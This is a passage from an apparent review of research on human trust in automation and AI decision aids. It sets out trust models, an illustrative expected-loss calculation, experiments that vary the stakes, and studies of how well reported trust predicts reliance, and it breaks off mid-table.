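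On this reading, perceived risk also includes workload, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the system. An operator who doubts her own diagnosis expects worse results without the aid, so she perceives more risk. The older idea that people weigh trust against self-confidence becomes one case of a broader comparison.

Wisniewski and colleagues illustrate the model with two drives to work. On one, the driver has allowed enough time and will probably arrive slightly early by staying on the interstate. An outdated navigation system recommends local roads, which may be congested by the time the driver reaches them. On the other, an accident has just blocked every lane, and a newer system that forecasts traffic recommends the next exit. Staying on the interstate will almost certainly make the driver late. Perceived risk is much higher after the accident, at least for a driver who understands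 what has happened, which gives the driver a reason to follow the advice.

Perceived risk in the Sandia model is different from what Mayer and colleagues meant by it. Their supervisor considers how much is at stake in handing over an account, apart from what he knows about the employee. In the Sandia model, he would consider how well he could manage the account himself. If it became too complicated for him, he would be more willing to hand it over, even though his opinion of the employee had not improved. This difference explains much of the apparent conflict over whether risk raises or lowers reliance. Following advice adds danger when a person can safely do without help, but may reduce it when doing without help is dangerous.

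The Sandia model describes the operator's position better because it compares two dangerous options. It also allows for more causes of bad decisions. Wisniewski and colleagues point out that a driver can judge a navigation system correctly and still follow it when ignoring it would be better. He may underrate his own ability to find the way, or risk aversion may lead him to weigh the possible outcomes differently. Training that corrected only his trust in the system would address neither cause.

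However, the model is hard to refute. A driver's attitude to risk can affect what he expects without the system, what he expects with it, and how he weighs the two. Because the same trait can enter the model in three places, a researcher could explain almost any choice afterwards. Wisniewski and colleagues acknowledge that questionnaires may miss small shifts in perception that are enough to change a decision, and they want experimenters to control the actual outcomes of using and not using the AI.

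Mathematical models of older automation compare options in a similar way. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, describe one based on decision field theory, a theory of how preferences build up while people deliberate. It gives automation a value V_A and manual control a value V_M. Each value is the sum of the payoffs under different faults, weighted by how much attention the person gives each fault. The person's preference for automation at step n is P(n) = (1 − s)P(n − 1) + V_A(n) − V_M(n), where s determines how fast earlier preferences fade. The equation has no separate variable for risk because the payoffs and weights include it.

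Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also propose a measure called relative risk, which is the proportion of tasks that fail with the automation on divided by the proportion that fail under manual control. A value below 1 means that tasks fail less often with the automation on. Because relative risk is based on actual failures rather than perceptions, it can serve as a standard for checking an operator's own estimate.

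A formal model of trust may be precise and still fail to predict how people behave. In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2019) based a framework for trust in robots on risk and ideas from game theory. They report that their own experiments partly supported the framework and partly conflicted with it.

### Losses that do not depend on the diagnosis

All the losses described so far result from a wrong decision about the task, but people may also fear what an AI aid will do to their organisation or their job. Solberg, Kaarstad and colleagues (2022) developed a framework of trust, perceived risk and reliance for AI aids in organisations, which their institute, IFE in Norway, outlines in *Trust in AI*. In this framework, trust and perceived risk both affect whether people decide to rely on the aid. People may trust it less because they doubt its reliability,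 cannot see how it works or have little power to direct it.

IFE lists risks such as exposing sensitive information and leaving the situation open to crime, sabotage or attack. It also lists personal risks, such as being made redundant or losing important skills or meaningful tasks to the system.

Several of these losses could occur even if every diagnosis were correct, and a more accurate aid might make some of them more likely. An operator whose aid has never been wrong has more reason to fear losing her job and fewer chances to practise diagnosing faults herself. She could therefore come to like using the aid less even as she trusts it more.

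Such fears are hard to fit into the Sandia model. It defines perceived trustworthiness by the outcomes a person expects with the AI's help, so an operator's fear of losing her job would make her see even a flawless aid as less trustworthy. Counting only outcomes that affect reactor safety would avoid this, but the model would then leave out a real reason for her reluctance. It is clearer to treat the possible loss of her job and skills as separate risks that she weighs alongside the aid's accuracy.

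A worker who refuses one recommendation ten minutes before a possible rupture does little to protect her job. Fear of redundancy therefore probably affects whether staff adopt an aid, or consult it in routine work, more than what they do in an emergency. The risk of sabotage still matters in an emergency, because an attacker might choose that moment to feed the aid false sensor readings, and the aid's good record would not protect against that.

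### An illustration with expected losses

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how stakes, checking and blame could affect the operator's choice. The expected loss of an option is the chance of an error multiplied by the loss it would cause. Suppose the aid is right 90 per cent of the time and the operator, working alone, is right 80 per cent of the time. If an error causes a loss of 10 units, the expected loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1 for following the aid and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for deciding alone, so she should follow the aid.

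If the loss from an error is 1,000, the expected losses are 100 and 200. The stakes are a hundred times higher, but the choice is the same because both expected losses grow by the same factor. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues' relative risk is 0.5 in both cases.

Higher stakes make checking more valuable. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), simulated users can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the AI and verify its answer at a cost. Suppose that the aid errs 10 per cent of the time, and that a check costs 5 and prevents 60 per cent of those errors. When an error costs 10, a check saves an average of 0.1 × 0.6 × 10 = 0.6, which is less than the check costs. When an error costs 1,000, it saves 60. In this example, checking is worthwhile once an error costs more than about 83, but no increase in stakes would justify ignoring the aid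 and deciding alone.

Now suppose that managers blame an operator more severely for errors she makes by following the aid, so that each one brings her 2.5 times the loss of an ordinary error. When an ordinary error brings a loss of 10, her expected loss is 2.5 if she follows the aid and 2 if she decides alone. She should now decide alone, even though her error rate is double the aid's. At these error rates, deciding alone is better whenever blame more than doubles the loss from an error made by following the aid.

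| Cost of an error | Follow unchecked | Decide alone | Check, then follow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | **1** | 2 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 200 | **45** |
| 10, with blame for following | 2.5 | **2** | 6 |
| 1,000, with blame for following | 250 | 200 | **105** |

*Expected losses in the illustration, with the lowest in each row in bold. The last column includes the cost of the check.*

When operators face blame and the stakes are high, checking is still the best option. An employer who sees operators ignoring a good aid might therefore get further by making checks easier than by urging people to trust it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which reviews studies of how people scrutinise AI answers, similarly finds that features that make checking easier have more reliable effects. Cited sources make checking easier, while an explanation may make an answer feel complete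 without making it easier to evaluate. Most of that evidence comes from tasks such as AI-assisted search and question answering, which are very different from control-room work.

Blame can also lead people to rely on a bad aid. If the aid were right only 70 per cent of the time, the operator would do better alone. But if an error made after overriding it brought her twice the loss of one made by following it, her expected loss from deciding alone would be 4, against 3 for following. She also can't count on blame shifting from her to the machine. In *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?*, Schoenherr and Thomson asked university students to assign responsibility for automation failures. The ratings for the operator, the developer and the AI added up to more than 100 per cent, so holding the AI responsible evidently need not reduce the operator's share.

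### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but a rupture may do a hundred times as much harm as a needless shutdown. As with false alarms, shutting down is then the better choice even when a real emergency is unlikely. If the aid recommends carrying on, and such recommendations are wrong one time in ten, the operator should reject the advice even though it is probably right. When some errors do much more harm than others, high stakes can therefore justify rejecting some of an accurate aid's advice, depending on whether it recommends carrying on or shutting down.

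The delay caused by a check may also do more harm when the stakes are higher. Sending the technician uses five of the operator's ten minutes. When an error costs 1,000, the check saves 55 on average after its own cost, so it stops being worthwhile if waiting adds more than a 5.5 per cent chance of losing another 1,000.

The calculation gives the aid's accuracy over all cases, but the operator has to choose between her diagnosis and the aid's only when they differ. If there are two possible diagnoses and she and the aid err independently, they will disagree in 26 cases out of 100, and the aid will be right in 18 of those, or about 69 per cent. She should still prefer the aid's diagnosis when they disagree, but a check is worthwhile once an error costs more than about 27. Errors are often correlated, however. If she and the aid both depend on the same drifting sensor, they may agree and both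 be wrong. A check that uses that sensor would prevent none of those errors, whereas checking the gauge on the reactor might prevent most of them.

People also respond to losses in ways that expected values don't capture. Loss aversion is the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. It makes no difference in the basic example, where every outcome is a loss, because doubling the weight of every loss leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. It could matter if following the aid also offered a gain, such as extra production.

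If an error is equally bad whether the operator follows the aid or her own judgement, she should choose the option with the smaller chance of error, however afraid she is. Fear changes her choice only if it distorts her estimate of those chances or makes an error by the aid feel worse than her own. Su (2026), in *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, defines perceived risk as "felt stakes and uncertainty" and suggests that high stakes may reduce people's tolerance for algorithmic errors faster than their tolerance for human ones. In the example, this would work like a penalty for following the aid that grew with the stakes. If the penalty made the aid's errors count three times as much when the stakes were 1,000 but had no effect when they were 10, the operator would follow the aid at the lower stakes but prefer her own judgement to its unchecked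 advice at the higher ones.

### Rival predictions

Experiments that simply compare "high risk" with "low risk" cannot separate these accounts. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and found that the meaning of "high-risk" was inconsistent, and that in several the risk was only part of the framing. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of driving automation, cites an international standard that defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Even that leaves open whether harm has become more probable because the aid is less accurate or because the person is. The models disagree most clearly when only one thing changes:

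- **Errors become more costly, whoever makes them.** Mayer and colleagues' threshold rises, so people should rely less on the aid. The expected-loss calculation predicts the same choice between the aid and one's own judgement, but more checking. Su's suggestion implies a shift away from AI advice in particular, with less change in how people treat human advice.
- **The task becomes harder for the person but not for the aid.** The Sandia model and the expected-loss calculation both predict more reliance. Mayer and colleagues' model predicts less if the difficulty makes the whole situation seem more dangerous, and no change if only the risk of following the advice counts.
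- **Managers punish errors made by following the aid more severely.** Mayer and colleagues' model predicts less reliance, since following has become riskier. The expected-loss calculation predicts that people will decide alone when stakes are low and check the advice when stakes are high.
- **People come to trust the aid more, while the task stays the same.** In Mayer and colleagues' model, reliance may rise but perceived risk should not change. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), a study of decision-support AI, instead treats perceived risk as an outcome that trust helps to predict, so perceived risk could fall as trust rises.

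To test these predictions, a researcher has to ask operators separately how risky they find the task, following the aid, and working without it. A single question about how risky the situation feels could get the same answer from an operator who is about to reject the aid and one who badly wants its help. The researcher also has to record whether operators check the aid's advice, because a count of accepted recommendations would not show that some respond to higher stakes by verifying good advice before they accept it.

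## Experiments that change what is at stake

The most direct way to test these predictions is to raise the stakes for some people or decisions and see whether trust and behaviour change. Researchers have done this with money, stories about roadside bombs, simulated bad weather and a virtual drop of 70 metres. People usually become more careful when they have more to lose. It is harder to say whether they also trust the aid less, partly because some researchers raised the stakes in ways that also made the aid look worse.

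### Forty drivers in the rain

One of the largest effects comes from a study of driving automation, not AI advice. For *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek put 40 people in a simulated car that could steer, hold its speed and monitor the road by itself for long stretches. Participants could watch YouTube on a tablet while the car drove, but had to take over if it signalled them to or failed. They had held a licence for about 14 years on average and had little or no experience of automated driving.

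Each drive covered the same 33 kilometres of highway and took about 15 minutes. On the first, the sun shone and the automation worked reliably. On the second, rain was heavy, visibility was poor, and the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. The researchers also told drivers that half of their payment depended on how well they drove, though everyone received the full amount. Eight times per drive, the researchers asked over an intercom how much the driver trusted the system at that moment, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

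Average trust was 5.72 on the low-risk drive and 3.77 on the high-risk one, a very large difference (d = 1.78). Drivers took manual control an average of 1.32 times on the low-risk drive and 3.32 times on the high-risk one. The share of time they spent looking at the tablet fell from 42 to 27 per cent. Trust, use of the automation and monitoring all changed in the direction that Lee and See's feedback loop implies.

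It is hard to tell what the drivers were responding to. Rain makes the situation more dangerous, and the payment makes an error more costly, but a car that drifts towards the lane marking also gives drivers evidence that it drives badly. Every model of trust predicts that people will trust an aid less after watching it perform badly, whatever the stakes. Ebinger and colleagues included the swerves because these seemed to make harm more likely, but this counts the automation's own failings as part of the risk, which Mayer and colleagues took care not to do. Ebinger and colleagues also told participants that each drive used a different version of the automation, so a driver who believed this had good reason to conclude that the second version was worse.

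Everyone also took the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this should have worked against their result, because people usually come to trust automation more as they use it. That answers the worry about familiarity, but the second car could also have seemed worse because drivers had just spent a quarter of an hour in one that never swerved. The experiment shows that people trust and use driving automation less when the weather is bad, money is at stake and the car wobbles, but not how much of the two-point fall in trust came from the wobbling.

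On the third drive, Ebinger and colleagues left out the rain and the money and made the automation fail instead. Twice it swerved hard into the next lane for about 20 seconds, early in the drive for half the drivers and late for the others. Trust fell by an average of 31 per cent after an early failure and 35 per cent after a late one. The researchers had expected early failures to reduce trust more, because new users understand a system less well, but they found no significant difference. With only 20 drivers in each group, they could easily have missed a real gap of 15 percentage points.

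Trust then recovered fully. Among drivers who experienced the early failures, it was already rising ten seconds after the second failure ended, and it kept rising for some time. Monitoring changed faster. Drivers watched the road more when the car failed and went back to the tablet soon after it was driving properly again. If that pattern is general, people may resume relying on a system before they say they trust it again, although the researchers caution that they cannot tell from their data whether trust and behaviour recover at different speeds.

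The experiment suggests that trust recovers fully from a brief, harmless failure when people keep seeing the system work. These drivers were sitting in the car and could see that the fault had passed, and nobody crashed. An operator who has stopped opening the diagnosis screen would not see the system working again, so the drivers' recovery does not rule out distrust that sustains itself.

### More checking without less trust

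To separate the effect of the stakes from that of the aid's quality, researchers have to make errors more serious without changing how the aid performs. One virtual-reality experiment comes close to this. Ebinger and colleagues cite it as a case where trust and verification did not match. Its 65 participants played technicians on another planet who had to walk out along a ramp to repair a machine. They first had to work out whether the atmosphere would damage the ramp and, if so, apply the right protective coating. An automated aid narrowed down the possible diagnoses for one group and gave the other group a complete diagnosis and the remedy. The researchers told both groups to verify the aid's output by checking instrument readings.

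The ramp was 0.5 metres above the ground on half of the trials and 70 metres up on the other half. A participant who applied the wrong coating and stayed on the ramp too long would see it break and appear to fall for a second and a half. People rated the high ramp as riskier, but they trusted the aid about equally at both heights. Participants whose aid gave a complete diagnosis checked more of the relevant readings when they were high up. Participants whose aid only narrowed the options had to consult the readings anyway, and height made little difference to how much they checked.

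The effect was moderate. Even at 70 metres, people with the complete diagnosis checked less than the other group (d = 0.69, compared with 0.94 near the ground). The aid was always right, so the extra checking never caught an error. The researchers also excluded three people who had never checked anything and were presumably the most reliant. Still, this is a cleaner test than the drive in the rain, because people learn nothing about the aid from a higher ramp. It suggests that people can demand more evidence before acting on an aid's advice without changing their opinion of the aid, as we would expect from Mayer and colleagues' distinction between trust and risk-taking.

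Extra checking is useful only if the aid makes mistakes and checking helps people find them. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) asked participants to choose the best uncrewed vehicle for each of a series of missions, with advice from an aid that was sometimes wrong. More money was at stake in some decisions than in others. Participants could verify the advice with a calculator, but each use cost them money. On the high-risk decisions, they paid for more checks, were more likely to reject wrong advice, and reported a higher workload. People who distrusted all the advice would also reject more of the wrong advice, but the increase in checking suggests that participants were at least partly finding the errors.

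Loft and colleagues also varied how much the aid revealed about its advice. With a more transparent aid, participants verified less, and high-risk decisions no longer took them longer than low-risk ones, but their decisions were no more accurate. They seem to have used the extra information in place of some of the checking. In a control room that could save valuable minutes, but the time saved would not be worth it if the display were convincing and the sensor behind it had drifted.

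A simpler experiment with older automation directly changed the consequences of errors. Sixteen people aged 18 to 28 and sixteen aged 65 to 74 did a counting task with an imperfect aid. As the consequences became more serious, participants relied on the aid less, and the older adults adjusted their behaviour less than the younger ones did. The researchers scored a participant as relying on the aid only if she agreed with it and did not do the count herself, so someone who counted everything and then accepted the aid's answer would score as not relying on it. The fall in measured reliance may therefore be largely a rise in checking, which the earlier expected-loss calculation supports, rather than a rise in rejected advice.

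Stakes may also affect how closely people's behaviour follows their trust. In 2017 Chancey's team warned some participants that poor performance would keep them in the laboratory longer without extra pay. Differences in the automation's errors changed people's trust, and through trust their compliance, only in the warned group. If checking advice takes effort, participants with nothing to lose may accept advice they distrust, while the threat of a longer session gives them a reason to act on their doubts. A low-stakes experiment could therefore find almost no link between trust and compliance even if a strong one exists in a hospital.

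### Raising the stakes of AI advice

The results with AI advice are less consistent. In *AI Trust*, de Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (2023) had 211 people recruited online play a game about choosing which mushrooms to eat, with recommendations from an AI model trained on data about real mushrooms. Everyone played two rounds of 12 mushrooms. The model was 96 per cent accurate in one round and 60 per cent accurate in the other. In the high-risk version, the player's character fell sick after one poisonous mushroom and died after a second. In the low-risk version, it fell sick only after three.

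When the AI was poor, people in the high-risk version rated their trust in it at 2.93 on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 3.98 in the low-risk version. When the AI was good, the difference was too small to rule out chance. But the stakes had almost no effect on how often people agreed with the recommendations. They agreed with the poor AI 79 per cent of the time at high risk and 81 per cent at low risk, and with the good AI 86 per cent of the time at both. On the virtual ramp, by contrast, the stakes changed people's behaviour but not their trust.

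However, the total number of agreements may hide a change in behavior. A player who is afraid of poison should become more willing to accept a recommendation to avoid a mushroom and less willing to accept one to eat it, and these two shifts would tend to cancel out in the total. The operator faces the same asymmetry when her aid recommends shutting down or carrying on, so a single compliance rate would be just as uninformative about her.

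The fall in trust is also open to question. Participants rated the AI after each round, when its bad advice might already have killed their character, so the lower ratings could reflect that harm rather than the danger they had felt while deciding. Another result does suggest that stakes affected their choices. Near the end of each round, de Brito Duarte and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to hand the next decision to the AI. With the poor AI, people in the high-risk version were less willing to do so.

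Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, focused on that kind of delegation. Their 360 participants each classified 20 mushrooms. For each mushroom, they could answer themselves or delegate the decision, without first seeing the AI's answer, to an AI that was right about 80 per cent of the time. Participants gained 15 points for a correct decision. For a wrong one, they lost 25 points in the high-risk group and 10 in the low-risk group. The final score could change a participant's payment by up to £2. The size of the penalty had no significant effect on how often people delegated or on how much they said they trusted the AI afterwards.

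People delegated only 35 per cent of their decisions, even though nearly nine in ten had said that they knew little or nothing about mushrooms. They were wrong about 45 per cent of the time when they answered for themselves, while the AI was wrong about 20 per cent of the time. At those rates, delegating in the high-risk group earned an average of 7 points per mushroom, while deciding alone lost about 3. In the low-risk group, delegating earned 10 points and deciding alone earned 4. A person who compared expected losses would have delegated every decision in either group, and the larger penalty made the case for delegating stronger. The null result therefore does not show that people weighed the stakes correctly. They may have wanted to make their own decisions, or not realised how often they were guessing wrong. The result also does not show that stakes never matter, since a maximum of £2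 is a small amount to have at stake.

Su varied the level of risk in stories about advice from an AI chatbot. Participants read about a woman who was worried about either her online account or a respiratory disease, and then read her conversation with the chatbot. In the high-risk stories, criminals had exposed her password or another outbreak was approaching. Trust based on the chatbot's competence was the strongest predictor of following its advice. Trust based on feeling cared for predicted it only when risk was low. If this holds more widely, a chatbot's warm manner will matter less to people when bad advice could hurt them most, which would be reassuring.

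But the evidence for that is thin. The stories described risks to Anna, and the 227 people recruited had nothing to lose whatever the chatbot advised. The stories also differed in more than risk. Anna was in her sixties or seventies in the high-risk versions and a college student in the low-risk ones. In the high-risk outbreak story, more and more bus passengers were wearing masks, while only a few were in the low-risk one. Readers of the high-risk story could have favoured masks because everyone else seemed to be putting them on.

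Fahnenstich, Rieger and Roesler (2024), in *Trusting under risk*, compared AI advisers with human ones. According to Fike and colleagues' summary, high risk reduced people's trust in the AI relative to their trust in the human, but their reliance shifted less than their stated trust. This fits Su's suggestion that people become less tolerant of algorithms as the stakes rise, and resembles the first mushroom game, where people said they trusted the AI less but kept agreeing with it.

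### Why the results differ

Some experiments create risk with small amounts of real money, and others with stories about a catastrophe that participants will not actually suffer. This difference does not neatly explain why the results vary. Money led to more checking with the uncrewed vehicles but made no clear difference to delegation in the second mushroom experiment. A pretend fall changed people's behaviour, but the pretend death of a game character mostly did not.

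Trust seems to depend more on whether people learned something about the aid as the stakes rose than on the stakes themselves. Trust fell when the car swerved and when a poor AI could poison the player's character. It did not clearly fall when only the height of a ramp or the size of a penalty changed. In two studies in Satterfield's dissertation, *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation* (2016), trust also fell when people experienced automation failures during training, but the evidence that greater risk reduced trust was mixed.

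This explanation has exceptions. Fahnenstich and colleagues changed the risk but not the AI's errors, yet trust in the AI fell relative to trust in the human. In *No Risk No Trust*, more dangerous driving situations also reduced trust. People may expect the aid to cope badly with a difficult situation even before it makes a mistake. An experimenter could test this by asking participants how accurate they expect the aid to be at each level of risk. If trust fell while expected accuracy stayed the same, danger alone would be reducing trust.

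Some of the remaining disagreement between studies arises because they measured different behaviours. Higher stakes increased verification in studies that recorded it, but had weak or inconsistent effects in studies that recorded only agreement or delegation. Participants in the second mushroom experiment could not check the AI's answer, so those who became more cautious had to choose between delegating the decision blindly and relying on their own poor knowledge. Unsurprisingly, a larger penalty did not clearly shift their choices in either direction.

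Reliance also depends heavily on what people can do instead of following the aid. In *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation* (2012), Lyons and Stokes had participants choose a route for a military convoy with the help of an automated map, which showed past attacks, and a human officer. Participants relied more on the automation when the risk of attack was high. They had to decide which source to believe, whereas the drivers in the simulator could take the wheel themselves, and experienced drivers probably believe that they drive well. This difference may explain why the two results seem to contradict each other.

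The convoy result is flawed too, because in the high-risk condition the officer always recommended a route that went against the record of past attacks, and he gave no reasons. Participants may have preferred the map because it showed them evidence, and they might have preferred a human with a good explanation just as readily. Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn (*In Automation We Trust?*, 2016) also questioned whether the officer's advice was consistent across trials, and noted that the experiment had only 40 participants.

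Pearson and colleagues gave a similar task to 126 students, but measured trust. Students who perceived more risk trusted the officer more, by about 0.23 of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of perceived risk, but their trust in the map was unaffected. The researchers present this as a direct contrast with the earlier result. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because they did not vary the risk and the students rated it after choosing a route. Believing the officer's warning might have made students feel in more danger.

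None of these experiments isolates the case on which the models disagree most, where the task becomes harder for the person but not for the aid. Heavy rain in the driving simulator could have tested this if the car had held its lane perfectly and the researchers had also measured how well people drove by hand. Ebinger and colleagues cite a desktop driving game in which burning cars and bodies on the road led people to take control more often. But those scenes also called for ethical decisions, which drivers may want to make themselves however good the automation is.

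### What a laboratory cannot reproduce

No ethics committee would let a researcher expose participants to a real chance of dying because they followed bad advice. Virtual reality comes closer to real danger than a story does, since people feel some fear on a high virtual ramp even though they know the floor is solid. But the participants on the virtual ramp found it less frightening by the end of the session, and they could take off the headset at any time. For *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, Stapel, Gentner and Happee studied 30 people driving a Toyota Corolla with driving support on real roads. The danger was real, but researchers on a public road cannot choose when a dangerous event happens or repeat it for every driver.

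Accountability is nearly as hard to create. A participant who loses £2 does not have to explain the loss to a manager, and nobody will read the log of her decisions at an inquiry. In the earlier example, blame was enough to reverse an operator's choice between following the aid and deciding alone. Payments for accuracy leave out this effect of blame, because they penalise an error equally whether the person followed the advice or overrode it. Researchers could at least make participants justify their decisions to someone with authority over them, and penalise the two kinds of error differently.

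The most serious gap may be participants' lack of experience. Most were students, people recruited online or drivers new to the automation, and they used the aid for about an hour at most. Experimenters also have to make failures common enough to study. In the second mushroom experiment the AI was wrong about 4 of the 20 mushrooms, whereas the operator of a good industrial system might not see an error for months and may have stopped looking for one by then. On the virtual ramp, people who received complete diagnoses checked them less and less over 32 trials, although the researchers had told them always to check. The decline was much smaller at 70 metres than near the ground, but 32 trials are too few to show whether danger would still keep people checking after a year of correct diagnoses.

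## Studies of whether reported trust predicts reliance

Every model described so far assumes that, other things being equal, people rely more on an aid they trust. Researchers test this by asking people how much they trust a system and recording how often they use it or follow its advice. They began in the 1990s with automatic controllers in simulated industrial plants and have recently turned to AI advice. Most of the correlations are positive but small. One reason may be that nearly all of them compare different people, while the models mostly describe what happens when one person's trust changes.

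### Pumps, faults and pasteurised milk

For *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Muir and Moray ran two experiments with a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Participants could control its pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. The researchers varied how accurately the pump delivered the required flow and how accurately its display reported that flow. Any sign of incompetence lowered participants' trust, even when it did not affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust in one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components.

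Muir and Moray reported a high positive correlation between trust and use. Participants used automation they trusted and took over from automation they distrusted. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) lists two correlations from this work, 0.71 and −0.16, each from only six people. With so few people, a correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.97.

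There is also evidence against the finding that faith matters most at the start. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated the pasteurisation tasks with 12 students and found that dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout.

Lee and Moray used a similar plant to study how trust and use change over time. In their 1992 experiment, the plant sometimes delivered more or less than the operator had set. The gap averaged 15, 20, 30 or 35 per cent, which they coded as fault sizes 1 to 4. The participants were inexperienced and rated their trust from 1 to 10. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report on cockpit automation, give the resulting equation, which with rounded coefficients is:

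T(t) = 0.57 T(t − 1) − 0.74 F(t) + 0.30 F(t − 1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t − 1)

T is trust, F is the size of the fault, and P is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible. Each step lasts six minutes. If trust has been steady and a 30 per cent fault (size 3) appears, trust falls at once by 0.74 × 3, or about 2.2 points. If the fault has gone by the next step and performance has not suffered, trust is only about 0.4 points below its starting level. If the fault stays, trust settles about 3.1 points below that level. Adding events from before the previous step did not improve the fit.

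Jieun Lee reports that trust partly recovered in the experiment even while the fault continued. This is consistent with the equation if performance improves, for instance because people learn to work around the fault.

In 1994 Lee and Moray published a second equation, for how much of the work people leave to the automation. In simplified notation, Raeth and Reising's version is:

A(t) = φA(t − 1) + b[T(t) − S(t)] + cB + noise

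A is the share of the work left to the automation, S is self-confidence, and B is the person's general bias for or against automation. The weights φ, b and c set how much each term counts. The equation includes both the comparison between trust and self-confidence and people's tendency to continue what they were doing before.

Suppose φ is 0.6 and b is 0.5, which are invented weights. If an operator's trust rises by 20 points relative to her self-confidence and stays there, she will hand over 10 percentage points more of the work at first, and eventually 25 points more. A researcher who measured her use soon after the rise would underestimate the effect of trust.

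The difference between trust and self-confidence has predicted use in later experiments too. Patton found this in a simulated warehouse and in a task where people had to detect hostile ships. In her third experiment, use was related to changes in this difference and to perceived workload. The self-confidence of Wiczorek and Meyer's students, however, did not affect their reliance.

Trust alone predicted use less well. Patton lists three correlations between trust and use from Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, all between −0.17 and −0.23. The experiment had only 18 participants, so the correlations may well be negative by chance. Even if they aren't, they don't contradict an equation in which use rises with trust, because the equation follows each person over time, while the correlations compare different people.

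### An average correlation of about 0.15

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed reported correlations between trust and dependence across people. The average correlation was quite low, and they concluded that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. They use "dependence" as a general term for reliance, including acting on alerts, leaving a silent system alone, and switching automation on.

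For an earlier version of the review, in her dissertation, Patton searched Google Scholar, human factors journals and conference proceedings for papers that mentioned trust together with dependence, compliance or reliance. She included only papers that measured both what people said about their trust and, separately, what they did. She excluded papers that reported only how accurate people's decisions were. Fourteen articles entered the general comparison.

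Patton reports an average correlation of 0.15 between trust and dependence, which means that trust predicted about 2 per cent of the variation in dependence. She gives the average as 0.13 in her discussion, but a simple average of the 25 correlations in her table is about 0.15. The individual correlations range from −0.23 to 0.71.

Even the average correlation of 0.15 may be too high. One study supplies five of the 25 correlations and about half of the total sample, and it seems to count the same 360 people more than once. Without that study, the average weighted by sample size is about 0.10. Selective reporting can also inflate the average. Wiczorek and Meyer reported a correlation of 0.31 between trust and reliance on a silent alarm, but gave no figure for the non-significant correlation between trust and compliance.

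Trust was more closely related to how much people watched the automation. People who trusted it more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. This fits Lee and See's account of how trusting operators come to miss faults, but the figure comes from two studies with 41 participants in total.

Patton and Wickens also examined experiments that changed the automation's reliability, and found that greater reliability raised trust ratings about twice as much as it raised dependence. For example, if a better alarm increased average trust by 20 points on a 100-point scale, people might follow it only 10 percentage points more often. A plant manager who surveyed operators' trust before and after an upgrade could therefore overestimate how much their behaviour had changed.

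### Trust and reliance with AI advice

These studies come from research on automation in general. Two recent studies of AI advice found somewhat stronger correlations, though still modest ones.

In *Not All Trust is the Same* (2026), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues recruited 300 people online, of whom 298 finished. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office. They saw data on 15 second-year students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong about four of the students. About half the participants saw the advice immediately, and the rest made their own choice first. Everyone filled in a trust questionnaire after the last case, without having learned which decisions were right.

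Participants agreed with the AI 73 per cent of the time, and agreement correlated with trust at 0.25. Some of that agreement was coincidence, because some participants would have reached the same answer alone. Participants who chose before seeing the AI's answer changed their minds 35 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and how often they did so also correlated with trust at 0.25.

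Trust and behaviour also responded to different influences. Participants who felt they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI but relied on it about as much as the others. Those who had to make their own choice first accepted more of the wrong advice, but this procedure had no overall effect on trust. If reliance mainly followed trust, one would expect the two to move together more closely.

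Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2025) found a stronger link in *The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice (TAIGHA) Scale*, which tested a new questionnaire with 385 people in the UK. Participants received AI-generated advice in a scenario about assessing symptoms, and their trust correlated with their reliance on the advice at 0.37. A questionnaire written for health advice may capture the relevant attitude better than a general one. But because participants were responding to a scenario, the study does not show how closely patients' trust would predict what they do about their own symptoms.

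A correlation of 0.37 means that trust predicted about 14 per cent of the variation in reliance. Someone who knew each participant's trust score could predict their reliance only a little better than someone who knew just the group's average reliance.

Another way to read a correlation is as the chance that the more trusting of two randomly chosen participants also relies more on the aid. If trust and reliance were unrelated, that chance would be 50 per cent.

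| Source | Correlation | Variation predicted | More trusting person relies more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patton's average for automation | 0.15 | 2% | 55% |
| Spillner and colleagues | 0.25 | 6% | 58% |
| Kopka and colleagues | 0.37 | 14% | 62% |

*The last column is a calculation that assumes both measures follow a bell curve.*

An employer who used a trust questionnaire to predict which operators would over-rely on an aid would therefore misjudge many of them, even if the strongest of these correlations applied.

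### Differences between people and changes within a person

Whether more trusting people rely more on an aid is a different question from whether one person relies more on it when her trust rises. Suppose three operators at a plant use the same aid for three months. Each month they rate their trust in it, and the plant records how many of the aid's recommendations each operator follows.

| Operator | Trust out of 10, month by month | Recommendations followed out of 100 |
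|---|---|---|
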